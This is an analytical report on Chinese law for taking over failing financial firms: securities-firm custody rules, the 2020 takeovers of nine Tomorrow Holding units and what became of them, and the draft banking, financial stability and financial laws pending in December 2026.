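The current *Securities Law* (中华人民共和国证券法, 2019), in force since 1 March 2020, lets the CSRC suspend a securities firm's business, place the firm in custody, take it over or revoke it. The CSRC can do so only if the firm's unlawful operation or major risks seriously harm market order and investors. The working rules are in the State Council's regulations, *证券公司风险处置条例* (2008, last revised in 2023), which also serve as the model for futures firms.

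Article 8 of the regulations lists five grounds:

- Governance is chaotic and management is out of control.
- The firm has misused client assets and cannot make good the loss itself.
- It has defaulted repeatedly, or on a large scale, when settling trades.
- It fails the risk-control standards and is in a major financial crisis.
- Something else may affect its ability to stay in business.

The CSRC can order custody or takeover on the same list of grounds, and may choose takeover when the case is serious. The governance ground is unusual because it concerns how a firm is run rather than whether it can pay its debts. It is probably the closest existing model for taking over a company whose dangers are not financial, although the Securities Law still requires harm to the market and investors.

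When a securities firm is in custody, a group of professional institutions runs its brokerage and other business involving clients. The group may include another securities firm. The troubled firm keeps the rest of its business and pays the costs, and the custody group bears none of the firm's losses.

Takeover covers the whole firm. Article 11 of the 2008 regulations specifies, as the banking and insurance laws do not, that the shareholders' meeting, the board of directors, the board of supervisors and the top managers stop work. The head of the takeover group acts as the firm's legal representative, the person who can sign on its behalf. The group takes possession of property, seals and account books, recovers assets, investigates staff misconduct and proposes how to deal with the firm's risks. Managers who refuse to hand over seals or records face fines of one to two times their annual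 income, or up to five times in serious cases.

A bank's shareholders could cite this article, like the 2001 closure regulations, against the NFRA's broad view of its powers, because the State Council provided for suspension expressly when it wanted it. The NFRA could answer that the article shows that suspension is a normal part of a takeover.

The regulations also require the takeover group to act diligently and report to the CSRC, and they bar people with a conflict of interest from taking part. Shareholders and creditors with evidence of misconduct can complain to the CSRC, which can order a correction or replace the group. This safeguard has a weakness, because complaints go to the agency that set up the group.

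Custody and takeover may each last 12 months and be extended by up to 12 more. A firm in either can move into administrative reorganisation (行政重组), in which it raises capital, restructures its shares, debts or assets, or merges. The firm must have truthful and complete accounts, a workable plan, and support from the provincial government or another party. The CSRC coordinates and guides the process, so new investors still have to agree to put in money. Reorganisation may last 12 months and be extended by up to six more.

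The outcome depends on the firm's condition when the takeover period ends. A firm that has recovered can resume normal business with the CSRC's approval. A firm that has not recovered but can pay its debts loses its securities licence, and its clients move to other securities firms. If the firm is insolvent, or rescuing its clients requires money from the securities investor protection fund, the CSRC must close it. A court may then liquidate its remaining assets. These rules cover firms that are neither healthy nor bankrupt, which the Insurance Law does not.

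The table compares the rules in force in December 2026.

| Firm | Trigger for takeover | Who decides | Maximum term | Effect on debts | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Actual or possible credit crisis that seriously affects depositors | NFRA | Two years | Unchanged | Normal business, merger or bankruptcy |
| Insurer | Seriously inadequate solvency, or a breach of the Insurance Law that harms the public interest and endangers or may endanger solvency | NFRA | Two years | Unchanged | Normal business, court reorganisation or liquidation, or revocation |
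| Trust company | Actual or possible credit crisis that seriously affects customers | NFRA | None in the Banking Supervision Law | No express rule; ordinary law leaves them unchanged | Article 38 sets none; it offers restructuring as an alternative to takeover |
| Securities firm | A serious case under one of five grounds, including loss of management control and misuse of client assets | CSRC | 12 months, plus up to 12 more | Unchanged | Normal business, administrative reorganisation, loss of the securities licence, or revocation |

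## What happens to owners and creditors, and what if two years are not enough?

During a takeover, creditors keep their claims and shareholders keep their shares, but neither has a say in running the business that gives those rights their value. The business usually passes to new owners, most of them state-backed, through sales, new investment or bankruptcy, none of which is legally an expropriation. This can take longer than the two years the law allows. Regulators took over nine firms on 17 July 2020, and the future of four was still unsettled when the limit ran out.

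### Creditors keep their claims

A takeover does not change a firm's debts, so creditors can still demand payment on the due date. They can also sue, although Article 134 of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law lets the regulator ask a court to suspend lawsuits and enforcement against the firm.

But a creditor whose claim is unchanged can still recover only what the debtor can pay. At Baoshang, the unprotected claims stayed with a bank that had lost its business. Bondholders of two insurers among the nine firms were left in a similar position.

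When 5.3 billion yuan of Tianan Property Insurance's ten-year bonds matured on 30 September 2025, the company paid neither principal nor interest, the first such default in China's insurance sector, according to Caixin's *Tianan Property Insurance Defaults on $730 Million Bond in First for China's Insurance Sector* (2025). Its sister company Tianan Life failed to repay a 2 billion yuan bond three months later, according to Caixin's *Tianan Life Misses Bond Payment, Testing Implicit Guarantees* (2025).

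Tianan Property's non-payment was consistent with the bond contract, which allowed repayment only if the company's solvency ratio would still be at least 100% afterwards, as S&P Global China Ratings (2025) explains in *保险公司次级债未能如期兑付，投资人需提高风险意识*. Insurers' capital bonds, unlike those of banks such as Baoshang, have no clause that cancels the debt. The holders therefore still have their full claim, plus interest accrued since 2020, but against a company whose insurance business now belongs to someone else.

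Policyholders did better because their contracts moved with the business. When the NFRA approved the transfer from Tianan Property, it required that the transfer not harm policyholders, insured persons or beneficiaries. Its notice did not mention other creditors. For Tianan Life, the regulator told the new insurer to protect creditors' rights, but the bondholders went unpaid there too.

### Shareholders keep their shares but lose control

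Neither the Commercial Bank Law nor the Insurance Law has a rule on shareholders' meetings, votes or dividends during a takeover. Regulators have filled the gap in their notices. In July 2020 the CBIRC gave the takeover groups at six insurers and trust companies all the functions of the shareholders' meeting, board of directors and board of supervisors, according to China Banking News' *China's Financial Authorities Take over Nine Insurers, Trust Companies and Brokers*.

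Under the Company Law, the shareholders' meeting approves the distribution of profits, so if shareholders cannot meet during a takeover, only the takeover group can approve a dividend.

Guosheng Financial Holding (国盛金控), a listed company, owned all of Guosheng Securities when the CSRC took over the securities firm in July 2020. The parent's third-quarter report, *2020 年第三季度报告正文* (2020), describes the effects. The parent might need about 2.45 billion yuan to repay bondholders in December 2020, and had been planning an interim dividend from Guosheng Securities to help cover this. After the takeover, it had to ask the regulators and the takeover group for that money. Meanwhile, several lenders stopped processing its credit applications, and a plan to sell new bonds stalled. Guosheng Securities was making higher profits than a year earlier.

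The parent's directors disagreed about whether it still controlled Guosheng Securities. Under Chinese accounting standards, control requires power over a company, a share in its variable returns, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. The board argued that the parent kept control because it was still the sole shareholder, the old management team was still at work, and the takeover was not meant to change who owned the firm. One director, Zhao Cen, voted against the accounts, arguing that the parent had lost control because the takeover group now exercised management powers and the subsidiary's governing bodies had stopped work (国盛金控, *2020 年前三季度业绩预告*, 2020).

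Zhao seems to have had the better argument. The managers stayed, but they worked under the takeover group's authority, and a shareholder that has to ask for a dividend hardly directs the company. The parent estimated that removing the subsidiary from its accounts would have cut its reported assets from 31.3 billion yuan to 14.7 billion and turned a nine-month loss of 80 million yuan into a profit of 95 million.

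Shareholders may still sell, because no takeover article freezes their shares, but few buyers want shares that carry no control. Zhongtian Financial, a property and finance group, was in the middle of buying shares in Huaxia Life, another of the nine firms. It had paid a 7 billion yuan deposit, and the sellers had assigned it the voting rights to 33.41% of the insurer. In July 2022, two years into the takeover, it was still warning investors that it might lose the deposit (中天金融's *关于继续推进重大资产重组事项的进展公告* (2022)).

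Directors lose their powers but don't automatically lose their posts, at least at banks and insurers, where the law has no rule on removing them. They also remain liable for what they did earlier. Under Article 89 of the Commercial Bank Law, the regulator can ban directors responsible for a bank's violations from the industry, for life if necessary, but a takeover alone does not impose this ban.

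### How ownership changes without expropriation

The most direct method is to order a shareholder to sell its shares. Article 37 of the Banking Supervision Law allows this only for controlling shareholders, when a bank has broken prudential rules and not corrected the problem in time, or when its conduct seriously endangers its soundness and harms customers. Article 151 of the Insurance Law covers shareholders who seriously harm an insurer through related-party dealings, endanger its solvency and refuse to correct the problem. Article 140 of the Securities Law covers shareholders responsible for a securities firm's failures in governance or risk control.

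An owner who sells under such an order is paid for the shares, so the order is not an expropriation. But none of these articles contains a method for setting the price, and an owner who must sell has little bargaining power. The regulator must also approve large buyers, which gives it considerable influence over who takes the shares.

New capital can reduce the old owners' stake without taking any of their shares. If a firm has 10 billion shares and an investor subscribes for 30 billion new ones, the old owners' stake falls from 100% to 25%. The legal basis is the Company Law and the regulator's approval of the change in capital. Shareholders of a joint-stock company, the usual form for banks and insurers, have no right to buy new shares first unless the company's articles or a shareholders' resolution grants one. But they can vote on a capital increase, which needs a two-thirds majority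 at the shareholders' meeting. If the takeover group votes in place of the meeting, shareholders lose that protection, and the legality of the dilution depends on the regulator's broad view of the group's powers.

Another method is to move the business to a new company and leave the old company's shares unchanged. Suppose an insurer has assets of 60 billion yuan, owes 70 billion to policyholders and has 5 billion of bonds outstanding. A new insurer with fresh capital takes the assets and the policies. The old insurer keeps only the bond debt and perhaps some lawsuits against its former controllers. Its shareholders still own 100% of it, but it is now a shell company.

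This method has a fairly firm legal basis for insurers. Article 138 of the Insurance Law lets the regulator order an insurer with inadequate solvency to transfer its insurance business, whether or not the insurer is under takeover. Banking law gives the regulator no such power, which is why the transfer of Baoshang's business was harder to justify.

Regulators have used variants of this method several times. At Anbang, the new Dajia group was to buy the shares of the life, pension and asset management subsidiaries, according to Dajia Insurance's *Announcement on Reorganization of Anbang Insurance Group* (2019). The old parent therefore lost its main businesses, although the shares in the parent itself were not sold. Haigang Life, another new state-backed insurer, took on all the assets and liabilities of Evergrande Life, which had belonged to the property developer China Evergrande (Yicai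 Global's *Chinese State-Owned Insurer Is Cleared to Take Over Evergrande Life*).

The main argument that the shell method is not expropriation is that shares in an insolvent insurer have no value, since policyholders and other creditors come first. That argument depends on an accurate valuation, and the owners have no vote on who does it. Tianan Property's last published solvency ratio was 237%, for March 2020, and it published none after the takeover. The figure was probably badly wrong, given what investigators found in Baoshang's accounts, but outsiders cannot check how large the shortfall was.

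Bankruptcy is the remaining method and the only one in which a court can cut shareholders' rights directly. Article 134 of the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law lets the financial regulator apply to have a firm reorganised or liquidated if it meets the bankruptcy test. A reorganisation plan can transfer the old owners' shares to a new investor. The shareholders vote on that part of the plan, but the court can approve it over their objection if it finds that it treats them fairly.

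### The nine firms of July 2020

The nine firms had all been part of the business empire of the financier Xiao Jianhua, whose Tomorrow Holding had also controlled Baoshang. Caixin's *China Extends Takeover of Nine Tomorrow Holding Units* (2021) puts their combined assets at nearly 1 trillion yuan, while Reuters' *China seizes financial firms linked to conglomerate* (2020) puts them at more than 1.2 trillion. Sources close to the regulators told Caixin that Tomorrow Holding had embezzled money from many of its financial firms.

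The CBIRC took over the four insurers and two trust companies, and the CSRC took over the two securities firms and the futures firm. Each takeover was initially for one year. In July 2021 both regulators extended the takeovers to 16 July 2022, reaching the two-year limit.

| Industry | Firm | Position at the limit, 16 July 2022 | Who controlled the business afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Huaxia Life | No exit yet | Ruizhong Life, a new insurer backed by a fund of other insurers |
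| Insurance | Tianan Life | No exit yet | Zhonghui Life, 80% owned by the state investor Central Huijin |
| Insurance | Tianan Property | No exit yet | Shenergy Property & Casualty, controlled by a Shanghai state company |
| Insurance | Yi'an Property | Cleared for reorganisation in court | The carmaker BYD, from 2023 |
| Trust | New China Trust | In court liquidation | Nobody; a court declared it bankrupt in 2023 |
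| Trust | New Times Trust | No exit yet | Unclear |
| Securities | New Times Securities | Takeover over since May 2022 | China Chengtong, a central state-owned group |
| Securities | Guosheng Securities | Takeover ended that day | State companies from Jiangxi province, through its parent |
| Futures | Guosheng Futures | Takeover ended that day | As for Guosheng Securities |

The CSRC's three firms were the easier cases. The CSRC had taken them over for hiding who really controlled them and for poor governance, but it reported that they met its risk requirements, so they were worth buying. Even so, two securities firms that had considered buying New Times Securities dropped out, as the Chinese broker Shengang Securities noted in a weekly research report. China Chengtong bought it instead. The firm left takeover in May 2022 and became Chengtong Securities. Its chairman described the move from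 private to state ownership in an interview with the China Securities Journal (2023).

Guosheng Securities kept the same sole shareholder, its listed parent, but state companies came to own most of that parent. The parent's controlling shareholders and another shareholder sold 50.43% of it to five Jiangxi companies for about 8.88 billion yuan, according to 格隆匯's *國盛金控(002670.SZ):控制權變更事項已簽署交易協議 7月14日股票復牌* (2022). The parent announced the signed agreement just before the CSRC ended the takeover with effect from 16 July (国盛金控's *关于子公司国盛证券、国盛期货结束接管的公告* (2022)).

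The sellers were under pressure to sell because the CSRC had been investigating the controlling shareholder since August 2020 and the takeover had damaged the parent's credit. Still, the sale was far from confiscation. The price valued the whole parent at about 17.6 billion yuan, roughly one and a half times the net assets it had reported in September 2020.

The regulator cleared Yi'an Property for court-led bankruptcy reorganisation just before the two-year limit (Caixin's *Another Tomorrow Holding Unit Cleared for Bankruptcy Reorganization*, 2022). Within a week, its bankruptcy administrator was advertising for investors (Caixin's *Tomorrow Holding's Bankrupt Insurance Unit Seeks Investors*, 2022). BYD bought the firm, which is the only one of the nine known to have gone to a private buyer.

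The three largest insurers took much longer. One was Huaxia Life, which had been China's third-largest life insurer by premiums. Its successor, Ruizhong Life, received permission to open on 3 July 2023, almost a year after the two-year limit, and was to take over Huaxia's assets, liabilities, staff and 661 branches, according to Yicai Global's *Huaxia Life's Successor Ruizhong Is Cleared for Business, With Biggest Registered Capital of Any Chinese Insurer* (2023). Eleven insurers and a Shenzhen state company had set up a 33.9 billion yuan fund to deal with Huaxia's risky assets, according to Caixin's *Private Equity Firm Is Said to Take Over Tomorrow-Linked Huaxia Life Assets* (2023). That sum is exactly 60% of Ruizhong's registered capital.

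Zhonghui Life, the successor to Tianan Life, also received approval to open in mid-2023. Central Huijin holds 80% of it, according to (Re)in Asia's *Chinese regulator grants approval for Zhonghui Life Insurance to begin operations* (2023). The regulator approved the transfer of the business in October 2023, 15 months after the two-year limit.

Tianan Property's case took the longest. In June 2022, five weeks before the two-year limit, it offered its insurance business for sale at 2.1 billion yuan on condition that the buyer keep all the staff (Caixin's *Tianan Property Insurance Offers Its Assets for $314 Million* (2022)). The full asking price would have covered less than half of the 5.3 billion yuan owed to bondholders, leaving nothing for shareholders. The eventual buyer, Shenergy Property & Casualty, was only established in January 2024. The NFRA withdrew Tianan Property's licence on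 13 June 2025, nearly three years after the limit. In March 2026, S&P Global China Ratings still described both Tianan insurers as in the process of resolution.

### Who was in charge after the limit?

The CBIRC does not seem to have announced what legal status the four remaining firms had after 16 July 2022. *Fate of Tian'An P&C Insurance finally unveiled* (Asia Insurance Review, June 2024) still described Tianan Property as a company whose management regulators had taken over in 2020. The wording may be loose, but if it is accurate, the takeover had by then lasted almost two years longer than Article 146 of the Insurance Law permits.

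No provision of the Insurance Law clearly covers a takeover beyond two years, and none extends the takeover group's powers while the regulator looks for a buyer. The regulator could have argued that Article 146 does not expressly forbid a second takeover of the same firm, but if it could start a new two-year period whenever it liked, there would be no real limit.

A better defence is that the regulator no longer needed a takeover. If the takeover group had appointed new directors and managers before July 2022, they could have stayed on as the company's ordinary management. The regulator could have used Article 138 to order the transfer of the business and Article 151 to restrict the rights of shareholders who had abused related-party dealings. Neither power has a time limit. Evergrande Life's business was transferred apparently without any announced takeover, which suggests that regulators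 can achieve the same result this way.

This defence is weakest on the appointment of the directors. Shareholders normally elect directors at the shareholders' meeting, and the Insurance Law does not give a takeover group that power. If the group had no right to appoint the new directors, they had no clear right to remain after the group's powers ended. The former owners were in a poor position to argue this, because Tomorrow Holding had held many of its stakes through hidden and sometimes illegal arrangements, and Xiao had been under investigation since 2017.

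New Times Trust is different because the Banking Supervision Law sets no maximum term for a trust company's takeover. The CBIRC could perhaps have extended that takeover lawfully, but it would still have needed a decision extending it. Its published decision ran only to 16 July 2022.

Comment by Chinese legal scholars on this period is hard to find. Xu's thesis on failing insurers dates from 2020, before these takeovers reached the time limit. Official policy on what should happen to failing insurers has since become clearer. In September 2024, the State Council's General Office issued guidance calling for high-risk insurers that cannot continue in business to lose their licences and enter bankruptcy, as S&P Global China Ratings noted that October. But as a policy document, the guidance cannot lengthen a statutory time limit.

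If a bank reached the two-year limit without a buyer, the takeover group's management powers would presumably end. The Commercial Bank Law has no rule on who would then manage the bank. By default, its own board would, possibly made up of the same people the regulator had removed from control two years earlier. The regulator could use Article 37 of the Banking Supervision Law to restrict their rights or, as at Baoshang, have the bank in bankruptcy proceedings by then.

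## What would the pending financial laws change?

The pending bills would keep the open-ended test for taking over a bank, but they would list what the regulator can do after taking over. The list includes selling the bank's business and writing down its shares and debts, neither of which current law expressly allows. Most of the detail is in the revision of the Banking Supervision Law. As of 5 December 2026, the NPCSC had passed none of the three bills, so regulators cannot use these powers yet.

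### Why three bills cover the same ground

The PBoC led the early work on the Financial Stability Law, which covers risks to the whole financial system. The banking regulator started revising the Banking Supervision Law, the statute it works under. The Financial Law is the newest; the Communist Party's Central Committee proposed it in July 2024, according to WilmerHale's *China’s Draft Financial Law and Key Regulatory Insights* (2026).

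The Financial Law is meant to be the "1" in a "1+X" system, a general statute that guides a group of special ones, according to Caixin. It overlaps with the stability bill because a general statute on finance has to deal with failing firms, which the stability bill already does. Caixin Global reported that parts of the stability bill went into the Financial Law draft, which is why some people expected the bill to be dropped. Conventus Law, a legal news site, compared the March 2026 draft of the Financial Law with the 2024 draft of the stability bill and found several provisions in common. Both would bring all financial activity under supervision and have regulators judge illegal finance by its substance rather than its form.

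If the NPCSC passes all three, they will rank equally, and differences between them could cause problems. Under the Legislation Law, a special rule prevails over a general one, and a newer rule over an older one. Suppose the banking revision passes in early 2027 and the Financial Law some months later, with different rules on who leads the rescue of a city bank. The banking rule would prevail as the more specific one, but the Financial Law's rule would prevail as the newer one. When it is unclear which rule should apply, the Legislation Law has the NPCSC decide.

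The legislature has tried to prevent this. One aim of the August 2026 changes to the banking revision was to align it with the draft Financial Law, according to China Daily's *Quality, effectiveness of financial services in focus* (2026).

### How far each bill has got

The PBoC made an earlier attempt in October 2020, while Baoshang was still under takeover, when it published a proposal to revise the Commercial Bank Law, the statute with the five takeover articles. Reuters reported that the proposal set conditions for a bank to file for bankruptcy and laid out steps for restructuring or leaving the market. Comments closed on 16 November 2020, but the proposal never became law. Legislative work on failing banks has since moved into other bills.

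| Bill | First public draft | First reading | Second reading | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Law | April 2022 | December 2022 | June 2024 | Still a bill; on the 2026 legislative plan |
| Revision of the Banking Supervision Law | November 2022 | December 2025 | August 2026 | Still a bill; not on the November agenda |
| Financial Law | March 2026 | June 2026 | November 2026 | Last day for public comment on the second draft |

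A restructuring of the financial regulators delayed the stability bill, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. Industry groups, including the Asia Securities Industry & Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA, *The First Reading Draft of the Financial Stability Law* (2023)), were still commenting on the first-reading draft in late January 2023. The Party and the government began the restructuring soon afterwards, and a bill that divides work among agencies could hardly go ahead until it was clear which agencies would exist. The second draft came out on 28 June 2024 for a month of comment. There is no sign of a third reading since, and the agenda for the November 2026 session, as Li reported it, did not include the bill.

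The banking revision also stalled. The CBIRC published its consultation draft on 11 November 2022, as Yang, Ge and colleagues describe in *An Overhaul of the PRC Banking Supervision Law* (2022), but a bill did not reach the NPCSC until three years later. Caixin Global's *China’s Sweeping Banking Law Rewrite Targets Hidden Risks* (2026) calls the bill the biggest overhaul of the law in more than twenty years and a shift from cleaning up failures to preventing them.

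The Financial Law has moved much faster. The Ministry of Justice and four financial agencies published the first draft, with 11 chapters and 95 articles, on 20 March 2026 (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, *From Sectoral to Unified*, 2026). The law had its first reading on 23 June and its second on 2 November.

### Early correction in the December 2025 banking draft

The December 2025 first-reading draft of the banking law revision would replace one article on takeover and restructuring with several that cover the period from a bank's first signs of trouble to its closure.

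Article 54 would require the NFRA to order early correction when it finds "hidden risks" at a bank, with a deadline and specific requirements. If the bank does not meet them, the NFRA would have to begin resolution promptly. Under this rule, the regulator would have had to set Baoshang a deadline in 2017, two years before the takeover.

Probably no one could enforce this duty. The draft does not define hidden risks, and the most obvious sanction is internal discipline for officials who neglect their work.

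Most of the tools for early correction are in Article 51, which would replace the current Article 37. They apply when a bank breaks prudential rules and misses the deadline for putting things right, or when its conduct seriously endangers the bank and harms its customers. The NFRA or its provincial office could then do several things that the current article does not provide for:

- order the bank to transfer assets or business;
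- order major shareholders to put in more capital by a deadline;
- order any responsible shareholder, or the person who actually controls the bank, to give up shares or control;
- limit the pay and benefits of directors, supervisors and senior managers.

Under the current law, the regulator can force only the controlling shareholder to sell shares. The draft would also let the regulator ban shareholders who abuse their position from investing in banks again.

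The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) points out that under existing rules, "major shareholder" covers anyone with 5% of a bank's shares or votes, and also smaller holders with significant influence, such as the right to appoint a director. A company with a 4% stake and one board seat could therefore receive a demand for capital, and the draft sets no upper limit on the amount.

The penalty for refusing may be too small to matter. A shareholder that made no illegal gain would pay a fine of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan. If the regulator had asked for 2 billion yuan, paying the fine would be much cheaper than complying. However, the regulator could also order the shareholder to return past dividends or sell its shares.

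Banking law would gain the power to order a transfer of business, which insurance law already has. But the bank itself would carry out the transfer, so its creditors would presumably still have to consent before another bank took over its debts.

### Six months of rectification

Article 55 of the December 2025 draft would let the NFRA send a rectification team into a bank when the bank's business is deteriorating or its governance is in serious disorder. The NFRA would have to inform the provincial government and the PBoC. Insurance law already provides for such teams, but the banking laws in force have no equivalent.

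If the bank recovers, the rectification ends. If it has trouble returning to normal within six months of the team's arrival, the NFRA must choose between restructuring, takeover, revocation and applying to a court for bankruptcy. It could not keep extending the monitoring, as it can under a law with no time limit.

Article 55 doesn't mention a credit crisis. On a broad reading, the NFRA could take over a badly governed bank that still pays all its depositors, because six months of monitoring had not fixed its governance. The narrower reading seems better, because the takeover power comes from Article 56, which requires an actual or possible credit crisis.

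### Takeover in the December 2025 draft

Article 56 repeats the current trigger word for word. It still says the NFRA "may" act, so the new duty of early correction doesn't become a duty to take over a bank. It also still leaves the procedure to other laws, so takeovers of trust companies would continue to have no maximum term.

The alternative to takeover becomes a little clearer. Under Article 57, the NFRA can guide and press a bank towards a merger, new capital from a third party, or a transfer of assets and debts. These steps should follow "market principles", which supports the view that the regulator cannot force an investor to take part.

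Under Article 58, the takeover group would still exercise the bank's management powers. It would also have a duty to take possession of the bank's property, seals and account books, represent the bank in lawsuits and arbitration, inventory its property and recover assets. It could also place some or all of the bank's business in custody with another bank, which would give arrangements like China Construction Bank's role at Baoshang an express legal basis.

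The article does not provide for suspending the shareholders' meeting or the board, which the NFRA did at Zhongbang. If the NPCSC passed the December text unchanged, a shareholder could argue that lawmakers chose not to write this power into banking law. The draft also omits the securities regulations' rules on conflicts of interest and on complaints against the takeover group. It has no special penalty for managers who refuse to hand over the seals, though a general fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for bank staff who break the law would probably apply to them.

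The strongest powers are in Article 59, and they belong to the NFRA. The takeover group can only propose them. During a takeover, the NFRA could:

- stop lending to responsible shareholders, controllers and their related parties, and call in existing loans early;
- dispose of some or all of the bank's assets, debts and business;
- stop some or all of the business and close branches;
- write down shares and debts, or convert debts into shares, "in accordance with regulations";
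- help arrange for a third party to take on assets, debts and business.

The second and fifth items would cover what happened when Mengshang and Huishang took on Baoshang's business. They do not settle whether a creditor must agree to a new debtor. The phrase "dispose of" debts suggests that the NFRA could act without the creditor's consent, but no sentence in the draft sets aside the ordinary contract-law rule.

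### How a write-down would work

Suppose a bank's accounts show 100 billion yuan of assets. It owes 82 billion to depositors and 10 billion to bondholders, so its shareholders appear to have 8 billion. Examiners then find that the assets are worth only 86 billion. The shareholders' 8 billion is gone, and the bank is 6 billion short of what it owes.

The NFRA could cancel the shares and 6 billion yuan of the bonds. Assets and debts would then be equal, but the bank would need new capital before it could operate normally. The NFRA could instead convert all 10 billion yuan of the bonds into shares, which would give the bank 4 billion yuan of capital and make the bondholders its owners. Depositors would lose nothing in either case.

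Under Article 59, the regulators could write down a bank's debt without a contract clause like the one in Baoshang's capital bonds. They could perhaps also write down the unguaranteed part of a large company's deposit, since a deposit is also a debt of the bank.

Much would depend on the valuation. If the examiners in this example had valued the assets at 93 billion yuan, the shareholders would still have had 1 billion, and cancelling their shares would have taken something of value. The December draft does not specify who values the bank, require shareholders to bear losses before creditors, or guarantee creditors at least what they would have received in a bankruptcy. It leaves such matters to unidentified "regulations". Owners could object that the state should not cancel property rights under rules that rank below a law, because the Legislation Law requires a law for the expropriation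 of non-state property. The NFRA would probably reply that a write-down only recognises losses that have already occurred.

### When the takeover ends

The December draft partly deals with takeovers that reach their time limit without a solution, since the regulator could no longer let the term expire and do nothing. If a bank cannot easily recover, or the term runs out, Article 59 would require the NFRA to revoke the bank, take a similar measure or apply to a court for bankruptcy.

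But the article sets no deadline for that step. If the NFRA needs another three months to prepare a bankruptcy application, it is still unclear who runs the bank in the meantime.

### Exit bans and provinces

The current law allows exit bans on a bank's managers and staff only during a takeover, a restructuring or a liquidation after revocation. Article 63 of the December draft would allow them as soon as a bank shows "major risks" and extend them to shareholders, actual controllers and others suspected of breaking the law. The same changes apply to property freezes. An owner who had moved money out of a bank could face both measures months before a takeover.

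Article 64 deals with provinces that organise the resolution of a bank. They could help arrange a restructuring, recommend measures to the NFRA or use powers the NFRA has delegated to them, but they could not order a takeover on their own authority. The managers of the deposit insurance fund and the industry protection funds could also take part.

### Companies that serve banks

The draft would also apply to some companies without a financial licence. Article 46 covers firms that supply banks with information technology, which would probably include an AI developer that sells a model to a bank. These suppliers would have to follow the banking rules on technology risk and could not take, store, pass on or use a bank's data without authority. The fine for a breach would be one to ten times the illegal gain, or 200,000 to 2 million yuan if there was little or no gain.

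This does not bring such suppliers within the takeover power, because Article 3 extends the law's supervisory rules only to other financial firms, such as trust companies, consumer finance companies and financial holding companies.

### What changed in August 2026

The second draft divided the chapter on supervisory measures into two, one on supervision and one on resolution, Xinhua reported. It also widened the list of measures. According to China Daily, the additions include:

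- revoking business licences;
- compulsorily transferring shares;
- requiring a firm under takeover to bring overseas assets back to China;
- requiring companies in the same group, in China and abroad, to provide necessary support.

The August draft's change in how it classifies the NFRA's powers could matter as much as the powers it adds. In the December draft, the NFRA could write down shares or dispose of a bank's debts only during a takeover. The August draft lists its powers as general resolution measures. If it no longer ties each of them to a takeover, the NFRA could use its strongest powers without first finding a credit crisis, appointing a takeover group or starting the two-year time limit. At least one measure, the return of overseas assets, still seems to require a takeover.

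Compulsory transfer goes further than the order to sell in Article 51 of the December draft. An owner can refuse an order to sell, pay the fine and keep the shares for the time being, but a compulsory transfer would presumably take effect without the owner's cooperation. It is the power in the bills closest to expropriation, and its fairness would depend on the price and on who receives the shares.

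The duty of group support may be hard to enforce abroad. A Chinese regulator can pressure a parent company in Beijing, but a subsidiary in London or Singapore has its own creditors and a local regulator that may object if money leaves.

The new chapter would also weaken the NFRA's legal basis for taking over trust companies, unless the extension clause in Article 3 mentions resolution too. That basis depends on takeover being one of the law's supervisory measures, and the change would move takeover to a chapter on resolution.

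The August draft is clearer about who leads a resolution. The NFRA would lead and organise that of banks that operate nationwide. For small and medium-sized local banks, the province where the bank is registered would lead, with guidance and cross-regional coordination from the NFRA. That is close to what happened at Zhongbang.

### What the two wider bills add

The Financial Stability Law would apply across the financial industries, so its resolution rules would cover insurers and securities firms as well as banks. The first public draft, from April 2022, had 48 articles, with separate chapters on preventing risks, defusing them and resolving failures, according to the law firm Han Kun's *解读金融稳定法草案系列（一）* (2022). The draft also covered the responsibilities of a firm's main shareholders and controllers.

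The December 2025 banking draft lacks two tools that were in the 2022 drafts. One is a bridge institution, a temporary company that holds a failed firm's business until a permanent buyer appears. Baoshang's regulators had to find or create permanent banks before they could move the bank's business.

The other was a pause on the right to terminate certain financial contracts. When a bank fails, the other parties to its derivatives contracts can normally end them all at once and claim the balance. If many do so on the same day, the bank may lose contracts that protected it against changes in interest or exchange rates. A short pause gives the regulator time to move the contracts to a healthier firm.

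The stability bill may also supply some of the "regulations" that the banking and insurance drafts cite for write-downs. If so, and if the sector laws pass first, regulators could not fully use the write-down power until the stability bill passes.

The Financial Law is broader still, covering a financial firm's entry into the market, its operations and its exit, and dividing supervision between central and local authorities. The justice minister, He Rong, presented the law in June 2026 and said it addressed insufficient supervisory measures and an incomplete system for resolving risks, according to Legal Daily. The law's provisions on resolution would be a framework for the special laws, so a bank's regulator would still look to the Banking Supervision Law for the details of a takeover.

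The November draft seems to leave this framework largely unchanged. The main changes that the legislature's spokesperson announced concern customers, asset management products, internet marketing and cross-border business. During the summer consultation, some people asked for stronger measures to resolve small local financial firms. According to Li, the spokesperson said only that the new draft had taken up some of the comments.

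### The powers compared

The middle column covers banks only. The last column names the version of the bill that contains each change.

| Power | Law in force in December 2026 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Early correction | Order to correct a breach of prudential rules | Duty to act on hidden risks (December 2025 banking draft, Article 54) |
| Rectification | None in the banking laws | Monitoring team, with a choice of next steps if the bank does not recover in six months (December 2025 banking draft, Article 55) |
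| Takeover | Actual or possible credit crisis that seriously affects depositors or other customers | Same test (December 2025 banking draft, Article 56) |
| Custody | No express provision | Takeover group may have another bank run the business (December 2025 banking draft, Article 58) |
| Transfer of business and debts | No express power | Express power (December 2025 banking draft, Articles 51 and 59); use of a bridge institution (2022 drafts of the Financial Stability Law) |
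| Write-down of shares and debts | Only where a contract allows it, or in bankruptcy | Express power "in accordance with regulations" (December 2025 banking draft, Article 59) |
| Removal of owners | Controlling shareholder may have to sell | Any responsible shareholder or controller may have to sell (December 2025 banking draft, Article 51); compulsory transfer of shares (August 2026 banking draft) |
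| Overseas assets and group support | No express power | Return of assets and support from group companies (August 2026 banking draft) |
| Exit bans | Managers and staff, during takeover, restructuring or liquidation after revocation | Owners and other suspects too, once major risks appear (December 2025 banking draft, Article 63) |
| Leadership | NFRA, with help from local governments | NFRA for nationwide banks, provinces for smaller local ones (August 2026 banking draft) |
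| Fines under a general financial statute | None | Up to 5% of annual turnover in particularly serious cases (March 2026 draft Financial Law, Article 87) |

### Criticisms and the drafters' answers

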